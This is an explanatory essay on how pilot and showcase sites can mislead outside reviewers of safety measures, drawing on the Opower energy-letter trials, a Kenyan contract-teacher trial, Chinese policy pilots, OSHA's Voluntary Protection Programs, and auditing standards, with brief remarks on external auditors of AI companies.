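# How pilot and showcase sites can mislead outside reviewers of safety measures

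## What a showcase site is and how it can mislead

A showcase site is a place that an organisation uses to demonstrate a measure to outsiders, whether or not it set the place up for that purpose. Suppose a chemicals distributor has a second employee at each of fifty depots check the labels and packing of hazardous shipments before they leave. An inspector wants to know how well the check works, and the distributor arranges visits to three depots. The inspector sees the second employees catch nearly every bad shipment and writes a favourable report. Every sentence in the report may be accurate, but its readers may still have the wrong idea of what happens at the other forty-seven depots, or at the same three a week later.

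Many showcase sites began as pilot sites, which are places, teams or groups of users with which an organisation tries a measure before wider use. "Site" here has the broad sense given in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015), which defines it as a setting in which someone might implement or evaluate one programme, including the people there, the programme as local staff deliver it, and the economic surroundings. A hospital ward can be a site, and so can a city or the first thousand users of an app. The inspector is an outside reviewer, a person or body that the organisation does not employ and that judges how well a measure works. Auditors, evaluators and journalists are also outside reviewers, including auditors paid by the company they examine.

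The inspector is assessing a deployed safety measure, meaning a safeguard in actual use rather than one in a policy document or a laboratory test. The inspector wants to know about ordinary practice, which is how the measure works on average across all its sites when no reviewer is present. Coverage is a separate quantity, the share of all sites, users or activity to which the measure applies. If the distributor has eighty depots and runs the check at only fifty, coverage is 62.5 per cent, and even a perfect estimate of how the check performs at those fifty leaves out the thirty depots without it.

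New safety auditors at AI companies will soon have to work with these distinctions. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic made voluntary pledges in December 2026 to hire external safety auditors by the end of that month. Like the inspector, each auditor will see only some of the company's products, teams and internal systems, while the company knows all of them.

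### Four routes to a false picture

Results at the three depots can differ from ordinary practice for several reasons, and more than one can apply at once. The distributor may have chosen depots with experienced managers and little staff turnover. The selection effect is the part of the gap that exists because the showcase sites were already better than the rest. Head office may also have sent those depots an extra checker for the month. The resource effect is the part of the gap produced by extra money, staff or attention. Finally, a checker who knows that an inspector is standing two metres away may open every drum instead of glancing at the top one. This is the observation effect, in which people or systems behave differently while someone watches.

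A different problem, version mismatch, occurs when the reviewer examines a version of a system that differs from the one in use, as when the three depots follow a new checklist and the rest still follow the old one. With software, this can easily happen by accident. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes one form, configuration drift, in which an AI company leaves the underlying model alone but changes the instructions, filters or tools around it, so that an earlier audit no longer describes the product.

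Researchers often call the observation effect the Hawthorne effect, after a Western Electric telephone factory near Chicago where a series of studies took place between 1924 and 1933. McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne (2014) recount in *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* that productivity rose in a selected group of workers whom managers supervised intensively as part of a research programme. Selection, extra attention and observation occurred together, so we cannot tell from the rise how much observation alone achieved, which is a good reason to keep the routes apart. When McCambridge and colleagues reviewed the evidence on the effect, they left out reanalyses of the factory data because management had changed other things at the same time.

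### Splitting the gap

Where every site runs the same version, the gap adds up like this:

observed result − ordinary practice = selection effect + resource effect + observation effect

In an invented example, the second check catches 60 per cent of bad shipments across all fifty depots on ordinary days. The three chosen depots would catch 70 per cent if head office left them alone, 85 per cent with extra staff, and 95 per cent with the extra staff and an inspector in the room.

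| Situation (invented figures) | Bad shipments caught | Added by this step |
|---|---|---|
| All fifty depots, ordinary days | 60% | – |
| The three chosen depots, ordinary days | 70% | 10 points (selection effect) |
| The three, with extra staff | 85% | 15 points (resource effect) |
| The three, with extra staff and an inspector present | 95% | 10 points (observation effect) |

The inspector sees 95 per cent, which is 35 points above ordinary practice. The three depots would produce the 70 and 85 per cent results under conditions that the visit has removed, so even a careful inspector cannot learn those figures from the visit.

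The split depends on the order in which the steps are counted. If extra staff helped weak depots more than strong ones and raised the average of all fifty from 60 to 80, counting the staff first and the choice of depots second would attribute 20 points to resources and only 5 to selection. The total would still be 35. The choice of depots comes first in the table because the distributor made its decisions in that order, but another order would be equally correct.

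The sizes are also invented, and the observation effect in the table is probably too large. McCambridge and colleagues pooled eight studies in which people were under observation or knew they were being studied, and found an odds ratio of 1.21 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.03 to 1.41). The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and the ratio compares the odds with and without observation. A ratio of 1.21 would raise the depots from 85 per cent to about 87, while raising them to 95 would take a ratio of about 3.4. McCambridge and colleagues advise caution with the pooled figure because the studies differed so much in what they measured and how, and they suspect that the size of any effect depends heavily on the task. Reviewers therefore have no standard correction for the effect of their presence.

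Each part of the gap needs its own remedy. To remove the selection effect, the reviewer has to choose the sites, for instance by drawing at random from a full site list, which covers every place where the measure should operate. But if the distributor learns of the choice two weeks ahead, it can send extra staff to those depots. If extra staff and being watched add as much at an average depot as at the showcase depots, the inspector would then see 60 + 15 + 10 = 85 per cent, which is still 25 points too high. An unannounced visit to the three showcase depots removes only the observation effect and also yields 85 per cent.

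To check for the resource effect, a reviewer can compare staffing and budgets across all the depots, or return after the extra checker has gone. Correcting for this effect alone would lower the figure only to 80. It is also the only part of the gap that the distributor might reproduce everywhere, by paying for extra staff at all fifty depots, so isolating it helps a reviewer judge what the safeguard could do. To check for version mismatch, the reviewer needs to compare the checklist at the visited depots with the one the others follow.

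### Design tests and operating tests

Financial auditors address part of this problem by distinguishing the design of a control from its operation. A control is a procedure a company uses to prevent or catch errors, such as the second check at the depots. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, a standard from the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies, an auditor tests a control's design by asking whether it would prevent or detect serious errors or fraud if competent people with the proper authority operated it as prescribed. The auditor tests its operation by checking whether such people do operate it that way. A walkthrough, in which the auditor follows one transaction from start to finish and questions staff along the way, is ordinarily enough to judge design. Testing operation over a longer period gives more evidence.

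The same distinction separates two kinds of report on firms that do outsourced work for other companies. The IAASB's *International Standard on Assurance Engagements (ISAE) 3402* (2009), a staff overview from the board that sets international auditing standards, describes both. In a type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the firm has described its controls fairly and designed them suitably. A type 2 report adds an opinion on whether the controls operated effectively throughout a stated period. According to the full text of the standard, in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *Assurance Reports on Controls at a Service Organization* (2022), a type 1 report gives no assurance that the controls achieved their purpose, because the auditor has obtained no assurance about how they operated. A type 2 report ordinarily covers at least six months, and the Cloud Security Alliance's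 *What is SOC 1?* (2025), a guide to the American counterpart, gives a typical period of six to twelve months.

One visit to one depot is type 1 evidence at best. Under the international standard, observing a manual control at one point in time provides no evidence about how it operates at other times. The PCAOB's *AS 1105*, on audit evidence, adds that observing a procedure is limited evidence both because it covers a single moment and because people may carry out the procedure differently when watched. Both standards also forbid auditors to project results from specially selected items to the whole population. That rule covers items the auditor picked, and the case for projecting is weaker still when the company picks them. The inspector can fairly report that the second check, done the way these depots did it that day, catches bad shipments, but the visits don't show how often staff at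 the other forty-seven depots do it that way.

The PCAOB accepts, however, that a walkthrough might also provide enough evidence of operation, depending on the risk, the procedures and their results. The international standard makes an exception for automated controls. Because computers carry out steps consistently, evidence that the firm designed and installed an automated control properly may also be evidence that it works over time, depending on the auditor's tests of other controls, such as those over changes to the program. So after one visit, a reviewer may have more reason to trust a scanner that blocks the release of mislabelled drums than an employee who checks the labels by hand.

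For AI products, the condition about program changes is the hard one to meet. Brundage and colleagues list many settings that can change a product's behaviour while the model stays the same, including filter thresholds, access to tools, and rules that send some users to a different model at certain times of day. A single inspection of such a product is good evidence only while those settings stay the same, and only for the users who have them.

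The timetable for the six AI companies raises the same difficulty. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies have committed to minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. A control that starts on that date will not have run for six months until 31 July. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline. An auditor who reports in the spring could vouch for the design of a new control, but for only a few weeks or months of its operation.

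### Why honest organisations have showcase sites

Organisations have good reasons to run pilots. A pilot limits the damage if a new safeguard fails or blocks legitimate work, and it lets staff repair faults before fifty depots depend on the safeguard. Extra supervision during a pilot is prudent. Starting with the best sites can also be sensible. Allcott argues that an organisation with limited capacity to expand, or with doubts about whether a programme works, gets the most for its money by beginning with the people most likely to respond. He makes this argument about Opower, an energy-saving programme whose first ten sites led to inflated predictions for the next 101.

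Safety can require researchers to be selective about trial sites. Allcott describes two large trials in the 1990s of carotid endarterectomy, an operation on a hardened artery in the neck. The trials admitted only experienced surgeons and institutions with low previous death rates, as a patient would want. They found the operation relatively effective, and its use nearly doubled. A later study of a broader set of hospitals found significantly higher death rates at those outside the trials, and drugs might have been the better choice for some patients and hospitals. The trials' entry rules produced this selection effect even though nobody had hidden anything.

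A showcase site can mislead reviewers without anyone intending it. A reviewer with two days to spend wants a site that is easy to reach and has staff who can answer questions, and such sites tend to be well run. Staff may also behave better under observation without being told to. *Monitoring patient care through health facility exit interviews*, a study of malaria treatment in Tanzania, lists anxiety, the novelty of the situation and a wish to meet the researchers' expectations as reasons why health workers might change their conduct under study. Brundage and colleagues point out that it is easy, often unintentionally, to audit whatever is most legible instead of what matters most for risk. The version reviewed can also differ from the version in use because of a routine software update the week after the audit.

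A distributor that picks its three best depots because they are close to the airport misleads the inspector by the same ten points as one that picks them to deceive. Intent matters more when the reviewer tries to correct for the choice of depots, because the company also supplies the site list and the staffing records. Brundage and colleagues grade audits of AI companies by how much confidence they can give. At the two lower grades, auditors may detect errors but are less likely to detect deliberate deception. The two higher grades, which are meant to deal with deception, were not yet feasible when they wrote in January 2026.

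## An energy-saving programme whose first sites were its best

Selection effects are hard to measure because someone has to find out what happens at the sites the pilots left out. Few organisations run the same measure in enough places, with good enough records, to make that possible. One exception is Opower, an American company that sold an energy-saving programme to electricity utilities. From 2008 its client utilities posted customers a two-page letter called a Home Energy Report. A bar chart at the top compared the household's electricity use with that of its 100 nearest neighbours in homes of similar size. The letter also gave energy-saving tips based on the household's past use.

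Almost every utility ran the programme as a randomised trial. Comparing the meter readings of households that got the letters with those of a control group that didn't showed how much electricity the letters saved. Allcott notes that the letters differed little between utilities except in frequency, which he adjusted for, and that households were generally unaware of being in a study. Extra resources, observation and version mismatch could therefore explain little of any difference between early and late sites.

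### Ten trials and a forecast

By February 2013, 58 utilities had started 111 trials covering 8.6 million households, about one in twelve in the United States. Some utilities ran several trials, typically because they began with one group of customers and added others later. Allcott counts each trial as a site. He had meter readings and personal details for the 508,000 households in the first ten trials, but only summary results for the other 101. He used the early data to forecast the later results, as an analyst advising on expansion might have done, then compared the forecasts with the actual results.

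Households that received letters at the first ten sites used 1.67 per cent less electricity in the first year than the control group. Allcott made two forecasts from this result, each adjusting in a different way for differences between early and later customers.

| First-year saving | Per cent of electricity use | Overstatement (percentage points) | Overstatement if run nationwide |
|---|---|---|---|
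| Forecast for the later 101 sites, by reweighting households | 1.66 | 0.41 | $560 million |
| Forecast for the later 101 sites, by linear adjustment | 1.92 | 0.66 | $920 million |
| Actual result at the later 101 sites | 1.26 | – | – |

The overstatements were calculated from unrounded figures, and the money column is based on the $138 billion a year that households spend on electricity at the 882 large utilities that could have joined. One forecast was about a third too high and the other about a half. The letters still saved energy at the later sites, but less than the ten large, careful trials had suggested.

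Savings kept falling as the programme grew. They were about 0.17 percentage points lower for each year later that a trial began, and the 46 trials that started after January 2012 averaged only 1.05 per cent. In a 2014 draft of the study, Allcott used the first ten sites to forecast that a nationwide programme would save $2.3 billion in its first year. His 2015 estimate, which drew on the characteristics of all the utilities in the 111 trials, was $1.45 billion. State officials use such forecasts, along with the results of early pilots, to set conservation targets and decide how much to spend on such programmes.

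### Why the early sites did better

Nobody seems to have picked the first ten sites to make the programme look good. Alex Laskey, one of Opower's founders, told Allcott that they began with people they knew, cold-called other utilities, and went ahead with whichever agreed. They talked to between 50 and 100 utilities to sign the first ten. According to Laskey, neither the company nor the utilities knew whether the programme would work on a large scale, let alone where it would work best.

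The utilities that agreed were still unusual. Many of the early clients were innovative or non-profit utilities. Investor-owned utilities mostly waited until the early results were in and state conservation rules had tightened. When they joined, their customers saved about half a percentage point less than customers of co-operatives and other non-profit suppliers, after adjustment for other differences between the utilities. Allcott suggests that customers of investor-owned utilities may be less engaged with their supplier and so less likely to act on its letters.

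The first ten sites also served richer and better-educated neighbourhoods. Mean income there was $73,800, against $59,300 at the later sites, and 35 per cent of adults had a college degree, against 27 per cent. Richer and more environmentally minded areas were more likely to adopt the programme and responded more strongly to the letters.

Some utilities deliberately started with heavy users, who have more electricity to save and who learn from the chart that they use more than their neighbours. When the programme did well, many of these utilities extended it to other customers. On average, each new group at the same utility saved 0.09 percentage points less than the group before. Adjusting for the groups' electricity use reduced that drop to 0.06, so targeting heavy users first accounts for about a third of it.

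Some selection favoured sites with lower savings. Large utilities were more likely to join, and their customers seem to have saved slightly less, perhaps because people in cities are less likely to know the neighbours in the chart. By 2013, investor-owned utilities, which had weaker results, had also become over-represented among Opower's clients. Even so, Allcott estimated that extrapolating from all 111 sites would overstate first-year national savings by $350 million.

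### Why detailed household data did not help

Analysts often try to deal with unrepresentative sites by adjusting for differences between the people there and the people elsewhere. Allcott had unusually good material for this. He began with twelve household characteristics and kept the four that clearly affected savings: electricity use relative to the neighbours, electric heating, a swimming pool, and the size of the home. His linear forecast then worked like this:

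forecast for later sites = saving at early sites + sum of (effect of each characteristic × difference in its average between later and early sites)

The reweighting method instead gave more weight to the kinds of early households that were more common at the later sites, until the averages matched.

Both methods depend on one assumption. Write τ for the average saving at a site among households with a given set of characteristics x. The forecast is right if

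average of τ(x) over early sites = average of τ(x) over later sites

The assumption is that the programme saves the same amount of energy, on average, in households with the same characteristics, whether they live at an early site or a later one. Allcott's figures show that this was false. Electric heating was much more common at the later sites, and homes with it saved about one percentage point more. The linear method therefore raised the forecast from 1.67 to 1.92 per cent, but the true figure was 1.26. The forecasts for individual sites were also uncorrelated with the results at those sites.

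One problem was that some of the important differences were between utilities. All the customers of an investor-owned utility have the same kind of supplier, so comparing them with one another can't show the effect of ownership. Some characteristics also had opposite relationships with savings within and across utilities. Within the first ten sites, for example, households in more Democratic-voting neighbourhoods often saved less once Allcott had allowed for other characteristics, but across utilities a higher Democratic vote was associated with larger savings.

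Data on the utilities helped more, but only after many of them had joined. Ownership, size and customer make-up explained just under a third of the decline over time. The rest may reflect characteristics that Allcott could not measure. Some of it could also come from national changes between 2008 and 2013 unrelated to which utilities joined.

Adding more sites did not solve the problem quickly either. Allcott tested how well a growing number of sites would predict the average of all 111. When he added sites in the order they had joined, the error did not come close to that of a random draw until only 10 to 30 sites were left to add. A fairly small number of randomly drawn sites gave a much better prediction. Adjusting for the utilities' characteristics was unreliable with fewer than about 25 sites.

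Careful trials are still useful when their sites are unrepresentative. When Allcott ignored the control groups and compared the treated households' energy use before and after the letters began, he estimated a saving of 2.92 per cent at the first ten sites, whereas the trials showed 1.67 per cent. That error was larger than the error from using the trials' results to predict savings at the later sites.

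### The same teaching programme under two managers

In a trial of contract teachers in Kenya, the sites were alike but different organisations ran them. Contract teachers work on fixed terms outside the civil service, for lower pay, and in principle keep their jobs only if they perform well. Earlier trials had found that they raised pupils' test scores. Justin Sandefur, a co-author of the new trial, wrote in a post for the Center for Global Development that many influential education studies were done in a single Kenyan province. His team wanted to know whether the country's education ministry could get the same results.

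Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, describe a trial in 192 government primary schools across all eight provinces. They sorted the schools into matched groups of three and assigned them by drawing coloured balls from bags. In each group, one school got a contract teacher through the ministry, one got a contract teacher through World Vision Kenya, the local branch of an international charity, and one got none. The contract terms, timing and rules were the same under both, and the same team tested the pupils.

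After 17 months, scores in the charity's schools were 0.18 standard deviations above those in the schools without a contract teacher, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 57th. In the ministry's schools the gain was 0.02, indistinguishable from zero.

Those figures are adjusted for scores before the trial, and the contrast depends on that adjustment. Without it, the gains were 0.15 and 0.12, a difference well within the range of chance. The ministry's schools happened to start with higher scores, so similar results at the end meant less progress. Bold and colleagues checked the draw and the test data, found no sign of a fault, and treated the imbalance as bad luck. That reading is reasonable and survived a range of further checks, but with 64 schools under each manager, the evidence for a gap is only moderate.

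Because schools were assigned by a draw, the charity cannot have done better by picking better ones. The trial therefore separates a selection effect from the effects of how an organisation runs a programme, which the Opower data could not do. Some of the gap looks like a resource effect from extra attention. When Bold and colleagues interviewed contract teachers afterwards, 96 per cent of those under the charity said their school had received a monitoring visit, against 85 per cent under the ministry. Pay arrived about two months late under the charity and three months late under the ministry. Late pay went with smaller gains in test scores, but this is only a correlation because the trial did not vary pay delays at random.

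Another part of the gap does not clearly come from selection, resources or observation. While the trial was running, the government hired 18,000 contract teachers nationwide. The teachers' union sued and went on strike until the government agreed to give them permanent posts. The agreement did not cover the teachers in the trial, but 38 per cent of those under the ministry thought the union represented their interests, against 15 per cent of those under the charity. If they expected permanent jobs too, a fixed-term contract gave them less reason to work hard. Bold and colleagues attribute roughly half the gap to this political reaction. The evidence is again correlational, but a small pilot would rarely reveal this mechanism, because the union was reacting to the size of the national programme.

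The ministry and the charity chose the trial's 14 districts partly according to where the charity had offices, and only schools with many pupils per teacher were eligible. The draw makes the comparison between the two managers fair within this group of schools, but it cannot show how either would do in the rest of Kenya.

### Pilots that shrink and pilots that do not

Selection and extra resources can also occur together. *Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2021) covers 633 policy trials that China's central government had started since 1980. The body that oversees many of them calls a balanced spread the most important criterion for choosing sites, but about 81 per cent of the trials took place in areas that were richer on average than the areas left out. Local politicians with better prospects of promotion took part in more trials. Provinces where a minister had previously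 worked received about 29 per cent more trials from that minister's ministry.

Local governments also spent about 5 per cent more on a policy area while running a trial in it. When a policy went national, Wang and Yang found no such rise in places that had not taken part in the trial. The central government did not fully allow for any of this. It was more likely to adopt a policy if the trial sites were richer or had happened to receive a windfall from land sales during the trial. Once policies went national, places that resembled the trial sites benefited more than others.

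*Site Selection and External Validity in Observational and Experimental Settings* (Ahlin, 2023), a theoretical paper, describes a simple way for such a bias to arise. An experimenter needs a site willing to try a risky treatment, and sites are more willing when they expect the treatment to work well. The sites that volunteer are therefore the optimistic ones, and if their forecasts are at all accurate, they also get better results. Laskey's account suggests that this played little part at Opower, where the utilities had no useful forecast.

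Pilots do not always exaggerate a programme's effects, however. Wang and Yang cite DellaVigna and Kim, who found little positive selection among the American states that lead in adopting new policies, and Gechter and Meager, who found limited site selection bias in trials of small loans and of cash payments to poor families. Allcott had found that 35 lenders that took part in randomised trials differed from 1,868 others in age, size, costs and several other respects, but the finding on loans suggests that lenders can differ in many ways without their loans having very different effects. Bold and colleagues point to a national deworming campaign in Kenya, inspired by an earlier trial, that the government extended successfully.

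A pilot can also understate what a measure will do elsewhere. Allcott notes that an organisation keen to try new programmes may already run several good ones, leaving less for a new one to improve. A hazardous-goods depot that already packs almost every shipment correctly would gain little from a second check, while a badly run depot might gain a lot. The right correction depends on the measure and on how the sites came to take part, and is sometimes upwards, so an outside reviewer cannot mark down every pilot result by a third.

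### What a reviewer can ask about an honest pilot

An outside reviewer who inspected Opower's first ten trials would have found little to criticise. The utilities had assigned households at random, the samples were large, and the results came from electricity meters. The ten sites were spread around the country, but this did not prevent bias from the choice of sites, even though a World Bank blog post on Allcott's work describes placing pilots in a variety of settings as a way to guard against it. The mistake would have been to apply the results to utilities that had not joined, and no check at the ten sites would have exposed it.

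Reviewers can usefully ask how the sites were recruited. At least 40 utilities had discussed Opower's programme with the founders but were not among the first ten. A reviewer who knew that would have reason to ask who those utilities were and how their customers differed. If a measure has already spread, the reviewer can ask for results in order of start date, which in Opower's case would have shown the decline.

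The Kenyan trial suggests that reviewers should also ask who will run the measure after the pilot and which parts of it will survive. In some schools, Bold and colleagues trained the committees of parents and staff that oversaw the contract teachers. Among the ministry's schools, the largest gains came where this training was combined with higher pay and central hiring, although only four schools had that combination. The government left the training out when it hired its 18,000 teachers. The version in the trial closest to the national programme had higher pay and central hiring but no training. Its estimated effect on test scores under the ministry was negative, though not statistically distinguishable from zero.

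## American "model workplaces" excused from routine inspection

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety in the United States, has been deliberately building a showcase since 1982, whereas Opower's founders signed up whichever utilities agreed first. Through its Voluntary Protection Programs, OSHA certifies worksites as "exemplary", publicises them as examples to other employers, and exempts them from routine inspections. OSHA is the outside reviewer at each plant, but it also promotes the programme. Much of what the public knows about the programme's weaknesses comes from people who checked OSHA's work.

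### How a worksite joins

Managers apply to OSHA in writing. Under the rules in force when federal auditors examined the programme, a site needed a safety system that had run for at least a year, involved both managers and workers, analysed and controlled hazards, and included training. It could not have an open enforcement case, or a citation in the past three years for a "willful" violation, OSHA's term for breaking the law intentionally or with plain indifference to it. Its injury and illness rate, averaged over three years, had to be below its industry's average for at least one of the three most recent years. If the workers had a union, the union had to agree.

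A team then visited the site, usually for three to five days and with two to six evaluators, according to *Statement of Jordan Barab* (2012), testimony to Congress by OSHA's second-in-command. The evaluators walked through the site, interviewed staff and managers, and recalculated the injury rates. In 2011, 63 per cent of teams included volunteers who worked for companies already in the programme and had taken a three-day OSHA course. Evaluators did not issue citations. If the site could not fix a hazard before they left, it had up to 90 days to do so, and OSHA sent enforcement staff only if the company refused to fix the hazard.

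Sites that passed received a plaque, a flag and a rating, and more than 95 per cent were rated Star, the highest level. The main practical benefit was exemption from programmed inspections, the visits that OSHA schedules on its own initiative. OSHA still inspected if a worker died, an accident put three people in hospital, or an employee made a formal complaint. Otherwise it relied on each site's annual report on itself and re-evaluated Star sites every three to five years.

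### What congressional auditors found in 2009

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the scheme in *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009). It analysed the membership database, drew a random sample of 184 case files from the federally run part of the programme, and read the records for every federal site where OSHA knew of a death between January 2003 and August 2008. It also questioned officials in all ten OSHA regions.

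Membership had grown from 1,039 sites in 2003 to 2,174 in 2008, partly because headquarters gave the regions yearly targets for new sites. Even then, the programme covered less than 1 per cent of American workers.

In the period that GAO examined, 32 people died at 30 member sites. OSHA required its regions to review a site's safety system after a death and decide whether the site should stay in the programme, but did not require them to document the review. None of the 30 programme files held any record of one. Regional managers told the auditors that five sites had withdrawn, five had gone on a year's probation, and seventeen had remained members until their next scheduled visit, while investigations at the other three were unfinished. One site that stayed had three fatal accidents in about five years. Another kept its Star rating after ten violations connected with a death, seven of them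 serious.

GAO also checked the injury rates on which membership depends. In 2007, 12 per cent of sites had a three-year rate above their industry's average. One site had 10.0 injuries and illnesses per 100 workers, against an industry average of 2.4. Evaluators need medical records to verify a site's own figures, but in almost 80 per cent of cases the region had not obtained the approval required to see them. Sites' annual reports disagreed with the evaluators' figures for the same period at 35 per cent of the sites where GAO could compare the two. One site reported a rate of zero when the true figure was 1.7.

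OSHA had no reliable estimate of the programme's effect on workplace safety. At its request, the polling company Gallup had sent a questionnaire to all 834 federal member sites, but only 34 per cent completed it and nobody verified the answers. Two-thirds of Gallup's report dealt with mentoring and outreach. OSHA officials accepted these criticisms but planned no further study, because they regarded members' low injury rates as the best measure of success.

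The agency tightened its procedures. GAO later marked all three of its recommendations as implemented, noting that OSHA now audited the regions' files every year and compared reported injury rates with what evaluators found. The third recommendation, to set goals and measures for the programme, led to an internal review that made 34 recommendations, nine of which OSHA had fully carried out by March 2013.

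### Deaths at certified sites

The Center for Public Integrity, a non-profit newsroom, published *Model workplaces not always so safe* in 2011 after its journalists spent eight months reading OSHA records and visiting member sites. They counted at least 80 workers who had died at these sites since 2000. Inspectors had found serious violations in at least 47 of the cases, and at least 65 per cent of the sites where someone had died were still members. OSHA's own list of deaths was incomplete, and the Center later reported that the agency had added cases the journalists had found.

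One of the 65 per cent was a Tropicana juice plant in Bradenton, Florida. In October 2005 a spark ignited solvent vapour there and burned a mechanic over two-thirds of his body. Inspectors found a dozen violations, two of them wilful. A company with that record would have had to wait three years to join, but Tropicana, already a member, kept its place and had its Star rating renewed 16 months after the fire. Tropicana said it had corrected the problems, and the Labor Department, OSHA's parent, said they were confined to one area of the plant.

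The Center for Public Integrity's *But does it work* reports that the plant also had a written programme for handling hazardous substances, which inspectors found "was not fully implemented". Managers at the Tobyhanna Army Depot in Pennsylvania knew that workers were not following the written procedure for pressurised tanks, one of which killed a man in 2003. Both sites had written controls that would fail an auditor's test of whether they operated in practice.

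The 80 deaths do not show that member sites were more dangerous than other workplaces. GAO's figures imply that about 520,000 people worked at member sites in 2003 and 885,000 in 2008, so 80 deaths in about eleven years is roughly one death a year per 100,000 workers. The national rate for 2007, calculated from the same audit, was at most about five. The comparison is crude, since 80 is a minimum and the national count includes farming and other jobs outside the programme's main industries. However, the journalists established that sites often kept their model status after a death, even one linked to serious violations.

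### The Inspector General's audits

The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Voluntary Protection Program* (2013) examined the programme next. Of 1,834 federal sites in the programme in the 2012 fiscal year, 157 had injury rates above their industry's average and 79 had received citations for serious violations after accidents, complaints or referrals. Together they made up 13 per cent of members. The Inspector General, journalists and GAO looked at different periods and samples, and each found that most sites in trouble stayed in the programme.

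| Who checked | Which sites | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|
| GAO | 30 sites with deaths, 2003–2008 | 17 stayed until their next scheduled review |
| Center for Public Integrity | Sites with deaths, 2000–2011 | At least 65% still members in 2011 |
| Inspector General | 79 sites cited for serious violations, 2008–2012 | 55 stayed with no change in status |

The Inspector General concluded that the 13 per cent were not fully protecting their workers. OSHA called that misleading, arguing that an above-average injury rate does not prove that a site is unsafe, because rates swing from year to year, especially at small sites, and are only one of the things evaluators consider. OSHA was right about that, but the same argument weakens its main claim for the programme, since a below-average rate does not prove that a site is safe.

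The auditors also tested a statistic that OSHA had given to Congress, that the average member's injury and illness rate was 52 per cent below its industry's. They compared the data behind the claim with the evaluators' reports for 63 sites, and at 38 of them the rates differed by half or more. Errors that large could make the average too high or too low, and OSHA had not recalculated the statistic when it found mistakes.

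By 2017 OSHA was handling known deaths more carefully. Under a May 2013 policy, it moved a member to inactive status within ten days if a death, or an accident that hospitalized three or more workers, led to an inspection. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs Require Better Information to Identify Participants* (2017) covers 23 sites that reported such events between 2013 and 2016, and OSHA had followed up properly at all of them.

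Deaths among contractors' employees were harder to trace. When a contractor reports a death, it may not mention that the accident happened at a member site, and OSHA had no usable list of which contractors worked where. One member had reported 1,478 contract workers and more than two million hours of contract work without naming any of the firms, and supplied a list of 97 firms only when OSHA asked. About 12 per cent of members, mostly in construction and other mobile work, did not have to report their contractors. The auditors found no deaths that had been missed in this way, but could not rule them out.

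### How much of the low injury rate is selection?

Supporters accept that the programme has had failures but argue that its overall record is good. Barab told Congress in 2012 that members outside construction had 45 per cent fewer recordable injuries and illnesses than their industries, and 56 per cent fewer that led to time off, restricted work or a transfer. Construction and mobile members had 60 per cent fewer recordable injuries and illnesses. Davis Layne, a former OSHA official who then led the participants' association, told the Center for Public Integrity that troubled sites were the exception and that OSHA's ordinary enforcement wasn't perfect either. Layne (2012) testified that he had started out as a sceptic but had come to think there was no better way to build a safety culture. Some workers told GAO that the programme had fixed hazards they had complained about for years.

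Members' injury rates cannot show whether the programme reduces injuries, because a below-average rate is a condition of membership. Levine (2012), an economist, gave an example in testimony at the same hearing, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*. Suppose 100 firms with average injury rates adopt the programme's methods, and the methods do nothing. Two years later some firms will have low rates by luck, and only those can join. The members will then have below-average injury rates and a record of improvement since they adopted the methods.

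A hypothetical example shows how large this effect could be. If each of the 100 firms has 100 workers, and the industry averages four injuries a year per 100 workers, each firm can expect 12 injuries in three years. If injuries occur independently of one another, about 46 of the firms will have 11 or fewer, and those 46 will average nine. The new members' injury rate would then be 25 per cent below the industry average through luck alone.

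That luck would not last, though, and over the next three years the same 46 firms would average 12 injuries again. Barab's figures cover all members, many of whom had joined years earlier, so luck at entry is unlikely to explain a gap of 45 per cent or more, but lasting differences between firms could. A firm with modern equipment and experienced staff will probably have few injuries whether or not it joins the programme, and it is also the kind of firm that applies. Some employees told GAO that managers used the programme's injury targets to press them not to report injuries, so under-reporting may widen the gap further. The reported gap therefore combines a selection effect of unknown size, any benefit from the programme, and errors in the data.

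Levine had already made a comparison that could separate them, in a study of a different policy. From 1996 to 2006, California's safety agency chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection at random. He and two colleagues compared 409 inspected firms with 409 similar firms that were eligible but not chosen. The inspected firms had 9.4 per cent fewer injuries afterwards and 26 per cent lower injury costs, with no detectable loss of jobs or sales. They counted injuries from workers' compensation claims because inspections often lead firms to keep fuller injury logs, which can look like a rise in injuries.

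A similar trial of the Voluntary Protection Programs would have to start before firms apply, since much of the improvement may come while they prepare. OSHA could offer application help to a random half of the firms that express interest, then compare compensation claims between the two halves, including firms that never qualified. To measure any harm from the exemption, it could restore programmed inspections at a random sample of member sites. Those inspections would also show ordinary practice at these sites, which accident investigations cannot do because they cover only sites where something has gone wrong.

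### Why decline is found late

Once OSHA has judged a site exemplary, it stops programmed inspections there and has fewer chances to discover that its judgement is out of date. The next evaluation is years away and may be late. In 2012, OSHA's national data listed 200 members, 11 per cent of the total, as overdue for a visit by an average of 449 days, though OSHA later accounted for some of them. Between evaluations, OSHA has the site's own reports. If those reports showed high injury rates, the rules at the time allowed three or four years to pass before OSHA had to act, and then gave the site two more to bring the rates down. Accident reports and complaints are the main independent check left, so OSHA may learn of a hazard only after it has hurt someone.

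In May 1999, a paper machine crushed a contract worker to death at Weyerhaeuser's paper mill in Valliant, Oklahoma. OSHA re-approved the mill as a Star site two years later, and within two months a paper machine killed another worker. Inspectors found the same violations as after the first death. OSHA removed the mill from the programme in 2003.

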